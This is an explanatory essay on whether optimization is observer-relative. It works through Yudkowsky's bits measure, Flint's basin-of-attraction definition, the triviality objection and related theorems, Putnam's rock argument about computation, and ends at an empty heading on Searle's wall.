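# Is optimization observer-relative? Choosing the target, the description of states and the baseline

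## How optimization is measured and what the measurement presupposes

Optimization, in the broad sense used here, means steering events toward a small part of a large space of possibilities. A chess player steers toward the few final positions that count as wins. Natural selection, without a mind or a plan, steers toward the few arrangements of molecules that can survive and reproduce. The concept matters most in agent foundations, the field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically. *Optimization*, a reference page by Dovetail, a research group in that field, describes optimization as something that "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space".

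Optimization has no accepted formal definition. According to *Defining optimization*, a companion page from Dovetail, people tend to feel that they know optimization when they see it but have trouble defining it. Measuring it requires three inputs. The first is the target, which is what the system supposedly optimizes for. It can be a set of states or a ranking of states from worse to better (a preference ordering). The second is the state space, the set of all states the system could occupy under a given description. That description may be a coarse-graining, which treats many detailed states as one. The third is a reference distribution, or baseline, which gives the probabilities that outcomes would have without optimization. The more an observer supplies these inputs, rather than the system itself fixing them, the less "this system is a strong optimizer" is a statement about the system.

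### Yudkowsky's measure

The most widely used measure of optimization comes from two blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality. *Optimization* (2008) starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a car, and most that formed a vehicle would serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. Its designers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. The measure expresses how small that target is as a number.

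1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, using the preference ordering of the process under study.
2. Take the outcome that actually occurred, together with every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher.
3. Find the reference probability of landing somewhere in that collection. If all outcomes are equally likely, this is just counting.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

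In one line:

bits of optimization = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

Each additional bit of optimization halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. At 20 bits, that share is about one in a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

For example, a tray has eight cups, ranked from A, the best, to H, the worst. A marble tossed blindly at the tray is equally likely to land in any cup. If the marble is found in B, the reference probability is one quarter, because two of the eight cups are at least as good as B, and the score is 2 bits. A marble in A would score 3 bits, and a marble in H would score 0, because every cup is at least as good as H.

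Now leave the marble in B and change the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Probability of doing at least as well as B | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2/8 | 2 |
| Reverse the ranking, so that H is best | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Let A and B together catch half of all blind tosses | 1/2 | 1 |
| Merge C to H into one cell, "elsewhere", and count the three cells equally | 2/3 | 0.58 |

The marble sits in the same cup in every row, and the score varies by a factor of ten.

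The score in the last row drops to 0.58 bits because the new cells are treated as equally likely, which is natural for someone who has only the coarse description and no other information. The merger alone would not have changed the score. If "elsewhere" keeps the combined probability of its six cups, six eighths, then A and B still hold one quarter between them and the score is still 2 bits. A merger can change the score without changing any probability, however, if it groups the marble's cup with a worse one. If the description does not distinguish B from C, the marble is in "B or C", three of the original eight cups are at least as good as that, and the score is 1.42 bits.

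The third row points to an ambiguity in the measure. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky divides the volume of the good states by the volume of the whole state space, which compares the outcome with a random pick from all possible states. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a post from the following month, he compares it with a prior measure "that describes the unoptimized probabilities". The two comparisons are the same only if an unoptimized process visits all states equally often, but most physical processes reach some states far more often than others. If cups A and B are wider than the rest, counting cups gives 2 bits and tossing marbles gives 1, and Yudkowsky's posts support both answers.

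The ranking alone is enough to show that a marble which has gone from E to B has moved up the ranking. *Order-theoretic optimization*, also from Dovetail, makes the general point that an ordering of states is enough to tell whether a trajectory is climbing, but comparing how strongly two trajectories climb normally takes more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function (numbers that record how much better one outcome is than another). Yudkowsky's formula uses a probability measure and no utility function.

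### Why chance does not score zero

A process that does no optimizing still scores above zero on average. A probability cannot exceed one, so the score cannot fall below zero, and unlucky tosses therefore have no negative scores to offset the positive scores of lucky ones.

For the eight equal cups, the possible scores from A down to H are 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits. A blind toss lands in each cup equally often, so its average score is 1.09 bits. The score is −log₂ p, where p is the reference probability of doing at least as well as the outcome achieved. As the number of equally likely outcomes grows, p for a random draw becomes close to uniform between 0 and 1, and the average score rises toward 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Half of all random draws then score 1 bit or more, and about one in 32 scores 5 or more.

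Statisticians use the same measure under the name S-value. It is calculated from a P-value, the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis and all the test's background assumptions are correct. In *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, Rafi and Greenland (2020) recommend converting P-values to S-values, using the formula −log₂ p, because people find coin tosses easier to picture. A result with p = 0.05 carries 4.32 bits, which makes it barely more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual standard for a valid P-value is that it be uniform between 0 and 1 when the hypothesis and assumptions hold, in which case the S-value averages 1.44 bits. Rafi and Greenland also warn against calling an S-value the information that the data supply against a hypothesis, since a different test with different assumptions would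 give a different number from the same data. An outcome's score in bits of optimization similarly depends on the chosen ranking, description of states and reference distribution.

Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, noticed the offset too. In a footnote to *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair puts the "default" amount of optimization at one bit, which is the median rather than the mean, but is uneasy about it because an average state should intuitively score zero. Altair prefers to subtract the score of the earlier state from the score of the later one. A marble that goes from E to B has gained 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits, and a marble that someone keeps tossing at random gains nothing on average. Taking the difference fixes the zero point, but the result still depends on the inputs. Reversing the ranking turns the same move from E to B into a loss of 0.81 bits.

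Yudkowsky treats a high score as a measure of surprise, meaning how unexpected the outcome would be if no optimization process were present. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this invites a mistake familiar from P-values. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, because inferring an optimizer requires comparing how probable the outcome is with one and without one, and the number of bits measures only the probability without one.

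### Flint's definition and the meaning of "small"

A blind toss that lands in B gets the same 2 bits as a skilled throw, so the score doesn't distinguish luck from skill. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids this problem by looking at what a system does from many starting points instead of scoring one result. The paper defines an optimizing system as a physical system that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The basin of attraction is the set of starting configurations from which the system ends up at the target.

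Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with an arbitrary number halfway through, the program still converges on the same answer. Billiard balls bouncing around a table fail the test, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after being pushed.

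The tray of cups meets Flint's definition if its surface slopes so that a marble starting in any of the eight cups rolls into A or B, and rolls back there after someone flicks it out. The target is wherever the marble reliably goes, so the result doesn't depend on luck and nobody has to guess at a preference ordering. In this respect, Flint's definition depends much more on the system's own dynamics than Yudkowsky's measure does.

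But whether the target is "small" and the basin "broad" depends on the other inputs, even though the marble rolls the same way in each case. If we count cups, the target is two out of eight, or a quarter of the basin. If we measure by blind tosses, and A and B are wide enough to catch half of them, the target is half of the basin. On the coarse description with three equal cells, it's two thirds, which few people would call small.

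A weaker definition could require only that the target be a proper part of the basin, so that at least one starting state lies outside the target. This needs no measure, but it would also count a tray as optimizing if the marble could end up in any cup except H. The definition would then no longer require steering toward something narrow.

The problem is worse in continuous spaces, where states can't be counted. Flint treats a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Suppose the ball's horizontal position x runs from −1 to 1, its height is x², and the target is the stretch where x is between −0.1 and 0.1. This stretch covers one tenth of the range of positions, which gives 3.3 bits, but only one hundredth of the range of heights (from 0 to 0.01), which gives 6.6 bits. The difference comes from choosing which variable to treat as evenly distributed. Altair notes that stretching or shrinking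 the axis doesn't change the result as long as each state keeps its probability.

How much this matters depends on the case. Flint also counts a growing tree as an optimizing system, because full-grown trees are an astronomically small fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a sealed patch of ground. Any measure spread even roughly evenly over those arrangements would give the same verdict. The verdict on the universe as a whole is less secure. The universe drifts toward maximum disorder, but Flint denies that this makes it an optimizing system (or allows that it's an extremely weak one) because disordered configurations already make up nearly the whole basin. That verdict rests on counting detailed configurations. If we describe the universe only by its level of entropy and count the levels equally, maximum disorder is only one of many states, and the universe counts as an optimizing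 system because it moves toward that state. Flint prefers the detailed count because the analysis should always be of a complete physical system. That is still a choice of state space and measure, and the drift toward disorder doesn't settle it.

Flint and Yudkowsky also measure the target's size against different sets of states. Yudkowsky compares it with the whole state space, and Flint compares it with the basin. The researcher Daniel Filan raised an objection in 2018 that applies to the first approach. He pointed out that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules inside the bottle and there are far fewer ways for them to be inside than to be anywhere. Under Flint's definition, the cap isn't an optimizer. Water that starts inside stays there, but water that starts outside doesn't tend to return, so the basin is no larger than the target. Dovetail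 still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases for any definition.

How robust a system looks also depends on which perturbations we choose to consider and how large they are. Flint doesn't require a system to withstand every kind. A ball in a valley recovers from a push, for example, but it won't roll to the bottom if someone reshapes it into a cube.

### Three meanings of "observer-relative"

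So far the inputs have varied, but this leaves open whether an observer must vary them. "Observer-relative" covers three claims here that differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest kind of relativity is relativity to a parameter. A train has one speed relative to the track and another relative to a car driving alongside it, but once the reference is settled, the speed is not a matter of opinion. Optimization is relative in at least this way. Altair treats the target as an "input parameter", and in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) adds that the equations will return a number for any ordering of states. Someone who ranks A first and someone who ranks H first can agree that the marble in B scores 2 bits on one ranking and 0.19 on the other. Parameter-relativity doesn't require an observer, since the system might supply the parameter. Altair thinks it usually does, and that in nearly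 all practical cases the system is "more or less objectively" optimizing for some criterion.

A stronger claim is that the inputs depend on the observer's interests. Somebody who wants to drive the Corolla would rank it above most rearrangements of its parts. A scrap dealer who pays by weight would rank nearly all of those rearrangements as equal to the car, so the car would score close to zero. Interests can also determine which states are worth distinguishing. Someone who has bet only on A and B has no reason to distinguish C from H, and will be content with the three-cell description of the tray. Two people can know all the same facts and still differ in these ways, so learning more about the system won't resolve their differences.

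The remaining claim is that the inputs depend on the observer's knowledge. This applies mainly to the reference distribution, at least if its probabilities express what somebody expects. Altair gives the example of a rocket on an imaginary planet, programmed to carry samples back to Earth. Someone who knows nothing about the system might spread the probability evenly over the whole volume of space containing both planets. Someone who knows about the fuel could spread it evenly over outcomes that release the amount of energy the fuel contains. Someone who knows still more could restrict it to orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Altair concludes that "there's not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization", and that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising an optimized outcome becomes.

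That last claim is too general. Someone who learns that cups A and B are wide will lower the score for B from 2 bits to 1, but someone who learns that they are narrow, and catch only a tenth of blind tosses, will raise it to 3.3 bits. A reference distribution also doesn't have to express anyone's expectations. The share of blind tosses that land in A or B is a frequency, which one can measure by tossing marbles, and it is the same whoever is watching. A score based on it depends on the choice of blind tossing as the comparison, but not on anything in the observer's mind.

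Deciding whether to describe a system as an optimizer also depends on what the observer knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky proposes adopting this stance when stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total message needed to describe what happens, and no equally good description leaves goals out. The chess computer Deep Blue meets this test because it's much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. A coin that always lands heads fails it, because "the coin always lands heads" already covers everything that "the coin wants to land heads" would. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion, meaning that it depends on what the predictor can predict and not only on the physics of the system.

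A single case can be relative in one of these three ways without being relative in another. Deep Blue's programmers gave it a procedure for scoring positions, which would rank one position above another even if nobody were watching the game, so its target is a parameter of the machine. The tray of cups has no such procedure. A marble that rolls to B from everywhere does at least single out B as the place where it goes. But a marble that is merely lying in B singles out nothing, and an observer can still rank B first and credit the marble with the full 3 bits. An observer can do the same for any object in any state, which is the basis of the triviality objection, the charge that everything optimizes something.

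## A rock at rest: the charge that everything optimizes something

The triviality objection is easiest to see with a rock lying in a field. Suppose somebody claims that the rock "wants" to stay where it is and has succeeded for ten thousand years. If a passer-by kicks it down a slope, they can say that the rock wanted to be in the field until the kick and at the bottom of the slope afterwards. Nothing the rock does could count against this claim. The same move works for a chess computer, a puddle or a cloud of gas, so if it is legitimate, calling something an optimizer doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

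The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem in 2008, in the first comment under Yudkowsky's *Optimization*. Hanson wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences unless we start with "a narrow enough prior on the space of possible preferences", that is, unless we treat most preferences as very unlikely before we look. He added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that beliefs about a system's preferences have to make predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He also explained that the problem rarely arises because most things we usefully call optimizers keep their preferences for longer than the time between our observations of them, and things of one kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. What we learn about a system's target therefore usually still holds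 when we next observe it.

This reply works only if the rock is disturbed. "The rock wants to be at this spot" wrongly predicts that the rock will come back after a kick, and the amended claim about the slope predicts nothing until the kick is over. But if nobody kicks the rock, "it wants to stay here" keeps predicting correctly, and the supposed preference never changes. To exclude the undisturbed rock, Yudkowsky needs his further requirement that talk of goals must shorten the description of what happens (the description-length reply).

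### A target that nothing can miss

The claimant's trick has a precise form. Call the complete sequence of states that a system passes through its history, and define a utility function over histories:

u(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually occurred, and 0 if h is any other history

Every system achieves the maximum of this function, whatever it does. The kick is no difficulty, because the kick is part of the history.

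Yudkowsky's formula gives this target a high score. If we look five times at a marble that never moves in the tray of eight cups, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible histories. If they are all equally likely, the history that occurred has a probability of 1 in 32,768, and no other history is as good, so the marble scores 15 bits. A marble that someone flicks about at random also scores 15 bits, and so does one that a skilled player works step by step into cup A. If we look ten times instead, all three score 30 bits. The score depends only on how many cups there are and how often we look, not on what the marble does.

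The mistake is choosing the target after seeing the history. Random flicking scores 15 bits only once in 32,768 tries if we name the target history beforehand, but every time if we pick the target afterwards to match what happened. The score then no longer measures improbability.

Hanson's remark that the problem stays theoretical now looks too optimistic. Petter Holme (2025), in *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, complains that researchers constantly fit targets to behaviour after the fact, because an explanation by optimization gives people a strong feeling of having understood. Holme imagines explaining why he agreed to mentor a young academic at another university. He agreed because the request came when he didn't feel overburdened, not because he wanted favours, a better CV or a reputation. A determined theorist, he suggests, would say that he was following a norm that evolved to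 keep people's commitments in balance. The theorist has moved from a decision that took seconds to a cultural process that took years, and has still found something that the decision optimizes.

That conversation is invented, but Holme also discusses a real dispute. In any language, a few words are very common and most are rare, in a regular pattern known as Zipf's law. In the 1950s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot derived such a pattern by assuming that speakers optimize the efficiency of their language. Herbert Simon derived a similar one from a random growth process that involves no purposes. When a model with a target and a model without one both fit the data, the fit is no evidence for the target. Holme demands that anyone who explains something as optimization show that optimization is happening, and not merely explain the facts by assuming it.

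One remedy would be to require the observer to name the target in advance. This rules out the randomly flicked marble, but not the rock. Anyone who knows how rocks behave can name "this rock stays put through the next five observations" as the target, and the rock will then score its 15 bits within the rule.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

The objection has a short version in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a total reward of zero, so every policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.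 Zero reward is a solution to that problem for any behaviour.

The zero reward alone poses little difficulty. If all outcomes tie, the probability of doing at least as well as the actual one is 1, so Yudkowsky's formula gives 0 bits. Everything then counts as an optimizer, but with zero strength. A stricter test would require a goal for which the system's behaviour is uniquely optimal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that this test excludes hardly anything. They treat a system purely as a policy, a rule giving the probability of each next action after any sequence of past inputs and actions. Time goes in steps, and there are finitely many possible inputs and actions. An observer who knows the policy looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a goal built into it. This environment receives the system's actions, sends back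 inputs, and on each step may also issue a success signal that the system cannot detect. The goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once. If no policy could achieve a higher probability in that environment, the observer can consistently treat the system as an ideally rational agent that believes it is there and pursues that goal.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that past inputs and actions always determine the next action. Their proof uses a construction that works for any deterministic policy. Here is that construction for a simplified rock, which has two inputs (push and no push) and two actions (move and stay), and which moves on the step after a push and otherwise stays.

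1. On each step the environment picks push or no push at random. Separately, it signals success with probability 3/4.
2. It compares the rock's action with what a rock would do.
3. If they match, the next step works in the same way.
4. If they differ, the environment turns into one where success never occurs again. McGregor and colleagues call this the doom environment.

An ordinary rock never enters the doom environment. Its chance of going n steps without success is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A strange rock that does the opposite of the normal thing on the third step gets only three chances and fails with probability 1/64. A subtler one does this only if it has just received two pushes. That happens with probability 1/4, so this rock fails with probability 1/256. Any departure from normal rock behaviour, however rare, lowers the probability of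 success, and only the ordinary rock has a success probability of exactly 1.

The details of the construction prevent ties. If success were certain on the first step, a rock that went wrong later would do just as well as one that didn't. If some input never came, rocks that differed only in their response to it would do equally well. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4.

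A random policy can't be the only optimal policy, because it is a mixture of other policies. Its success probability is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. A random policy can still tie for optimal. In the doom environment, every policy has a success probability of zero, so all of them are optimal, as they are under Ng and Russell's zero reward.

So the test does draw a line, but in the wrong place, because the rock is uniquely optimal for something while a chess player who chooses between two openings by tossing a coin is not. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognize agents by some special feature of their behaviour. Further experiments on the rock wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of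 inputs, and the right response to each sequence is built into the testing environment.

The construction is powerful largely because the observer is free to invent the rock's beliefs. In inverse reinforcement learning, the environment is usually given and only the goal is unknown. A teleo-environment supplies both, and it need not resemble the rock's actual surroundings. The rock has to "believe" that if it ever fails to behave like a rock, it will permanently lose any chance of success. McGregor and colleagues themselves suspect that such a belief would rarely, if ever, be useful for explaining a real agent. Their framework identifies which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system, but it cannot yet rank those attributions by how good or natural they are.

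They think bounded rationality might provide the answer, by comparing a system only with others that have similar limits. Their companion paper adapts a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs the second one but can't remember passing any. A driver who always exits takes the first, and one who always continues never leaves. A driver who exits with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. So a coin-tosser is uniquely optimal among drivers without memory. The theorem rules this out for policies in general.

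This shows that the comparison class matters, but narrowing the class can't stop the rock from counting as an optimizer. A policy that beats every possible rival also beats every rival in a smaller class, so narrowing the class only makes it easier for a policy to be uniquely optimal. Excluding the rock requires limits on the goals and environments that an observer may attribute to it.

### Least action and functions that only fall

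Every target so far was chosen to fit a result that was already known. But physics has quantities that systems appear to optimize and that nobody chose in this way. The best known is action, which in ordinary mechanics is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over time. According to the principle of least action, of all the routes by which a system could get from one configuration to another in a fixed time, it takes the one with the least action.

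The rock obeys the principle of least action. Suppose a 1-kilogram rock on frictionless ice starts at one spot and is at the same spot two seconds later. If it stays put, its kinetic energy is zero throughout, and so is its action (with potential energy set at zero on the ice). If it slides a metre away and back at a metre per second, it has half a joule of kinetic energy for two seconds, so its action is 1 joule-second. Any excursion across the ice has an action above zero, so staying put is the optimum, and we could have said so beforehand.

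A commenter on Yudkowsky's second post asked whether the principle was therefore "infinitely" intelligent by his definition. If the actual path is the single best one in a continuous range of paths, the score is normally infinite, because the share of paths that do as well is zero.

But the principle ranks routes, and optimization in Yudkowsky's sense concerns outcomes. Every route in the comparison ends at the same place at the same time. The physicist chooses that end point, and the principle doesn't favour one end point over another. "Least" is also inaccurate. In general, the principle requires the action to be stationary, which means that small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to a first approximation. For a weight on a spring, the actual path has the least action only over stretches shorter than half an oscillation. Over longer stretches, some nearby paths have less. If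 least action were the spring's target, the spring would count as optimizing over a short stretch of its motion but not over a longer stretch of the same motion.

People have read purpose into the principle for centuries. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, describes how scholars have treated it as a survival of teleology, or explanation by ends, in Enlightenment physics, and finds the usual accounts of teleology's death incomplete. Philosophers still debate whether the principle is teleological. Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that it no longer has teleological implications, because physicists can derive it as a limiting case of quantum theory. Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, replies that a derivative principle can still have metaphysical implications, but then interprets this one as a constraint on how a system develops over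 time, which explains without citing causes. On Glick's reading, the rock doesn't need to aim at anything. Holme makes the more deflationary point that the modern version of the principle is an equivalent reformulation of Newtonian mechanics. If so, a rock that minimizes action is just following Newton's laws, as planets and footballs do. Every mechanical system would then meet the target perfectly, so we couldn't use it to tell which of them are optimizers.

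A theorem about dynamical systems seems to support the charge more strongly, because it does concern where systems end up. In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact space (roughly, closed and bounded) has a continuous function that never increases along any trajectory. The negative of this function is a utility function that the system never lowers. It depends on the dynamics as a whole rather than on one observed history, so it isn't post hoc.

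A function that never increases may still be constant. Conley's function falls only at states to which the system can't return, even with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. A frictionless pendulum returns to its starting state after each swing, so the function must return to its starting value. Since it never rises during the swing, it can't fall either. The function is therefore constant along every trajectory of this pendulum, and no later state is better than an earlier one. The same is true of the rock at rest. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs straight down, and Conley's function falls along with the energy.

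Conley's theorem therefore gives every such system a function but doesn't make every system an optimizer. Where the function does fall, the dynamics determine the direction, but they don't fully determine how states rank. Imagine a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. A ball with friction runs down from the ridge into one valley or the other, so both valley floors have to rank above the ridge. No trajectory connects the two floors, so the theorem allows either to rank above the other, and an observer can't tell from the dynamics which valley the system "prefers".

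### Which targets to allow

The natural response is to restrict what counts as a target. The discussion under *The ground of optimization* tested this on a rock. Flint had considered replacing the set of target configurations with a preference ordering, but worried that every system would then be an optimizing system, because some ordering would always fit. A commenter doubted this and gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens, even after somebody moves the rock out of the box. The commenter thought only a constant ordering would fit this system, and that if we allow constant utility, we should also allow a target set that contains every configuration. Flint agreed, and noted that the target set and the basin of attraction are then the same size, so the degree of optimization is zero.

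The exchange contains two separate restrictions, a ban on constant utility and a requirement that the target be small compared with the basin. The ban alone excludes very little. It rules out Ng and Russell's zero reward, but it allows a utility function that is 1 everywhere except in a single state the system never visits, and nearly every system maximizes that function. Flint raised a harder case, a utility that rises with entropy. Thermodynamics guarantees that all physical systems would increase it. Since nearly all configurations have high entropy, nearly all would have almost the same utility, and Flint wanted a way to count such a utility as close to constant. Closeness is a matter of degree, which a ban on constant functions doesn't capture, so it requires a measure over configurations.

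Another restriction would forbid targets defined over whole histories and allow only rankings of states. This would exclude some systems. A system that goes from A to B to C and back to A can't be moving up any ranking of those states, because A would have to rank above itself. Yudkowsky accepted the consequence that a process that cycles through preferences isn't optimizing, unless the cycling is itself valuable. But whether a system cycles can depend on how we describe its states, as an example from a commenter on *Optimization* shows. A jailer comes every few hours and offers food, water or a good book, and a sensible prisoner doesn't choose the same thing each time. The prisoner returns to earlier states if we describe them only by the last choice, but each choice is an improvement if we also include hunger, thirst and boredom.

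The same device allows histories as targets again. If we add a clock reading to the description of the state, "A at one o'clock" and "A at four o'clock" are different states. The system then no longer repeats a state, and its actual history is a set of states, which the restriction permits. So whether a target concerns states or histories depends on what we include in the state.

The requirement of a small target and a broad basin does better, even with the clock. If the target is the rock's actual history, with all its times and places, then a rock that starts two metres to the left stays there and never joins that history, so the basin is no broader than the target. The claimant could widen the target to "whatever a rock would do from wherever it starts", which is in effect what the testing environment rewards. But that target includes every history the rock's dynamics allow, which makes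 it as large as the basin. There is again no narrowing, so the rock fails the requirement in both cases.

That is a good answer to the claim that everything optimizes something, and it relies on how the system behaves from other starting points, which an observer doesn't choose. But it still needs a measure to say that one set is small compared with another. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists trivial targets among the difficult cases and compares them to the familiar argument that any sequence of choices fits some utility function. It says trivial targets pose no serious challenge, although a good definition has to make clear why.

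### Water, attractors and bottle caps

Many ordinary things pass the test that the rock fails. Water running downhill reaches the same lake from anywhere on the surrounding slopes, and carrying a bucketful back up only delays it. In the discussion of the essay, Flint accepted that even the bouncing billiard balls are an optimizing system if the target is for all of them to be stationary, rather than in a particular arrangement. A commenter pointed out that a knife in regular use gets blunter from almost any starting condition and that a leaf in the sun turns yellow, and worried that anything which reliably changes with age would qualify. Flint said of decay, as he did of the universe's drift toward disorder, that the target is hardly smaller than the basin. This is plausible for a leaf that rots into soil, but less obvious for the knife, at least if we describe the knife by its sharpness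 and not by all its atoms.

Dovetail accepts the result. Most attempts to define optimization count a trajectory as optimizing if it heads for an attractor, which is a state or set of states toward which nearby trajectories converge. *Defining optimization* concedes that very simple systems with attractors are poor examples of something that people find interesting because it is surprising or impressive. Dovetail's researchers still "tend to bite this bullet", and look for the interesting cases among agents, which they treat as a narrower class.

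It's hard to define optimization in a way that excludes flowing water without also excluding better examples. One could require that an optimizer be able to accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later, since water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. This would exclude water and keep the chess player, but it would also exclude Flint's square-root program and much of natural selection, which can't favour a harmful mutation because its descendants might benefit. Yudkowsky was unwilling to disqualify a process for being simple or predictable. A program that plays provably perfect checkers is as deterministic as running water, and he thought it absurd to conclude that playing checkers takes no optimization.

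In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan uses the bottle cap against a different kind of definition, which says that a system optimizes for a goal if the goal has a higher value than it would if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled. The cap qualifies because without it the water would spill or evaporate. Yudkowsky's criterion excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any goal. Filan was uneasy about excluding it this way, since a clumsy optimizer might also be easiest to predict from its source code, and offered his liver as a second case. A liver is complicated, and his counts as optimizing his bank balance under the definition, because if it were missing or scrambled he would be dead and earning nothing. Given the rest of his body, he could hardly think of anything his liver might do that would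 leave him with more money.

A commenter replied that both objects are at least downstream from optimizers, namely the cap's designers and natural selection. Filan agreed that this was relevant but thought the proposed wording was still too loose, because it would make the Earth's crust downstream from an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. He later found that the definitions also exclude some real optimizers. He drew on cases that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised to show that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. If a competent backup would have achieved the same result, an optimizer makes no difference, but it is still an optimizer.

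Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system and ideally let us check for optimization without running the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) adopts this view and uses the cap to illustrate it. On this view, whether something is an optimizer "is a property of its internal structure", meaning the algorithm it physically implements, and not of its inputs and outputs. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective, and planning algorithms because they search through possible plans. The cap doesn't qualify because it runs no such search, although people optimized it to hold water.

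This excludes the rock, the cap, the liver and the running water, and it avoids the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, which concerns only behaviour. But it can exclude too much. The commenter who put the rock in the box also preferred to define optimization by computation, and suggested planning toward a goal as a first attempt, but admitted that this left out evolution and would need broadening. The approach also assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a lump of matter is running, and the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle brought the triviality charge against that assumption.

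## Putnam's rock and Searle's wall: the same charge against computation

Philosophers say that a physical object, such as a laptop, implements an abstract computer program if it goes through the steps that the program specifies. The debate about implementation mostly uses finite automata, which are simpler than programs. A finite automaton has a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. If it takes no inputs, the next state depends only on the current one. For example, an automaton with two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, runs ABABABA and so on for ever.

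A blinking lamp implements this automaton if we let "lit" stand for A and "dark" for B. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the simple mapping account, a physical system implements an automaton if there is a mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states that preserves the transitions. If A leads to B in the automaton, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to A, it must go next into one that maps to B. Several physical states may map to the same computational state, as in any real computer, where a range of voltages counts as a 1.

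Putnam himself had proposed this definition in the 1960s. In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that it is far too broad, because every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite automaton without inputs. He was attacking functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right organization, such as running the right program. On that view, a rock that runs every program would have a mind.

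### Putnam's proof

The one physical premise the proof needs is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam's reason was that radiation from natural clocks reaches everything and keeps changing it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof to attack it but accepts this premise. He says that even if some systems do repeat a state, showing that all the others implement every automaton would be a strong result.

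1. Take a rock and a period, say from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the period into seven minutes.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. Since the rock never repeats a state, no state belongs to two collections.
3. Choose any automaton and write out seven steps of its run.
4. Map each collection to the automaton's state at that step.

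The table does this for Putnam's automaton, which alternates between A and B, and for another that cycles through C, D and E.

| Minute starting at | Rock's states | Alternating automaton | Cycling automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | C |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | D |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | E |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | C |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | D |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | E |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | C |

For the alternating automaton, the physical counterpart of A is being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and the counterpart of B is being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock alternates between the two during the seven minutes, so it satisfies the definition. For the cycling automaton, we just group the same collections differently.

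The mapping doesn't change with the time of day. Putnam uses the time only to pick out which states he means, and any total state in s₃ would count as A whenever the rock was in it.

Putnam claimed less about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock has no keyboard or screen. He argued only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers shows how odd this is with an example of two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other tests step by step whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, a device that implements the first machine also implements the second, with all its internal steps. Internal organization would then add nothing to behaviour, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave.

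### Searle's wall

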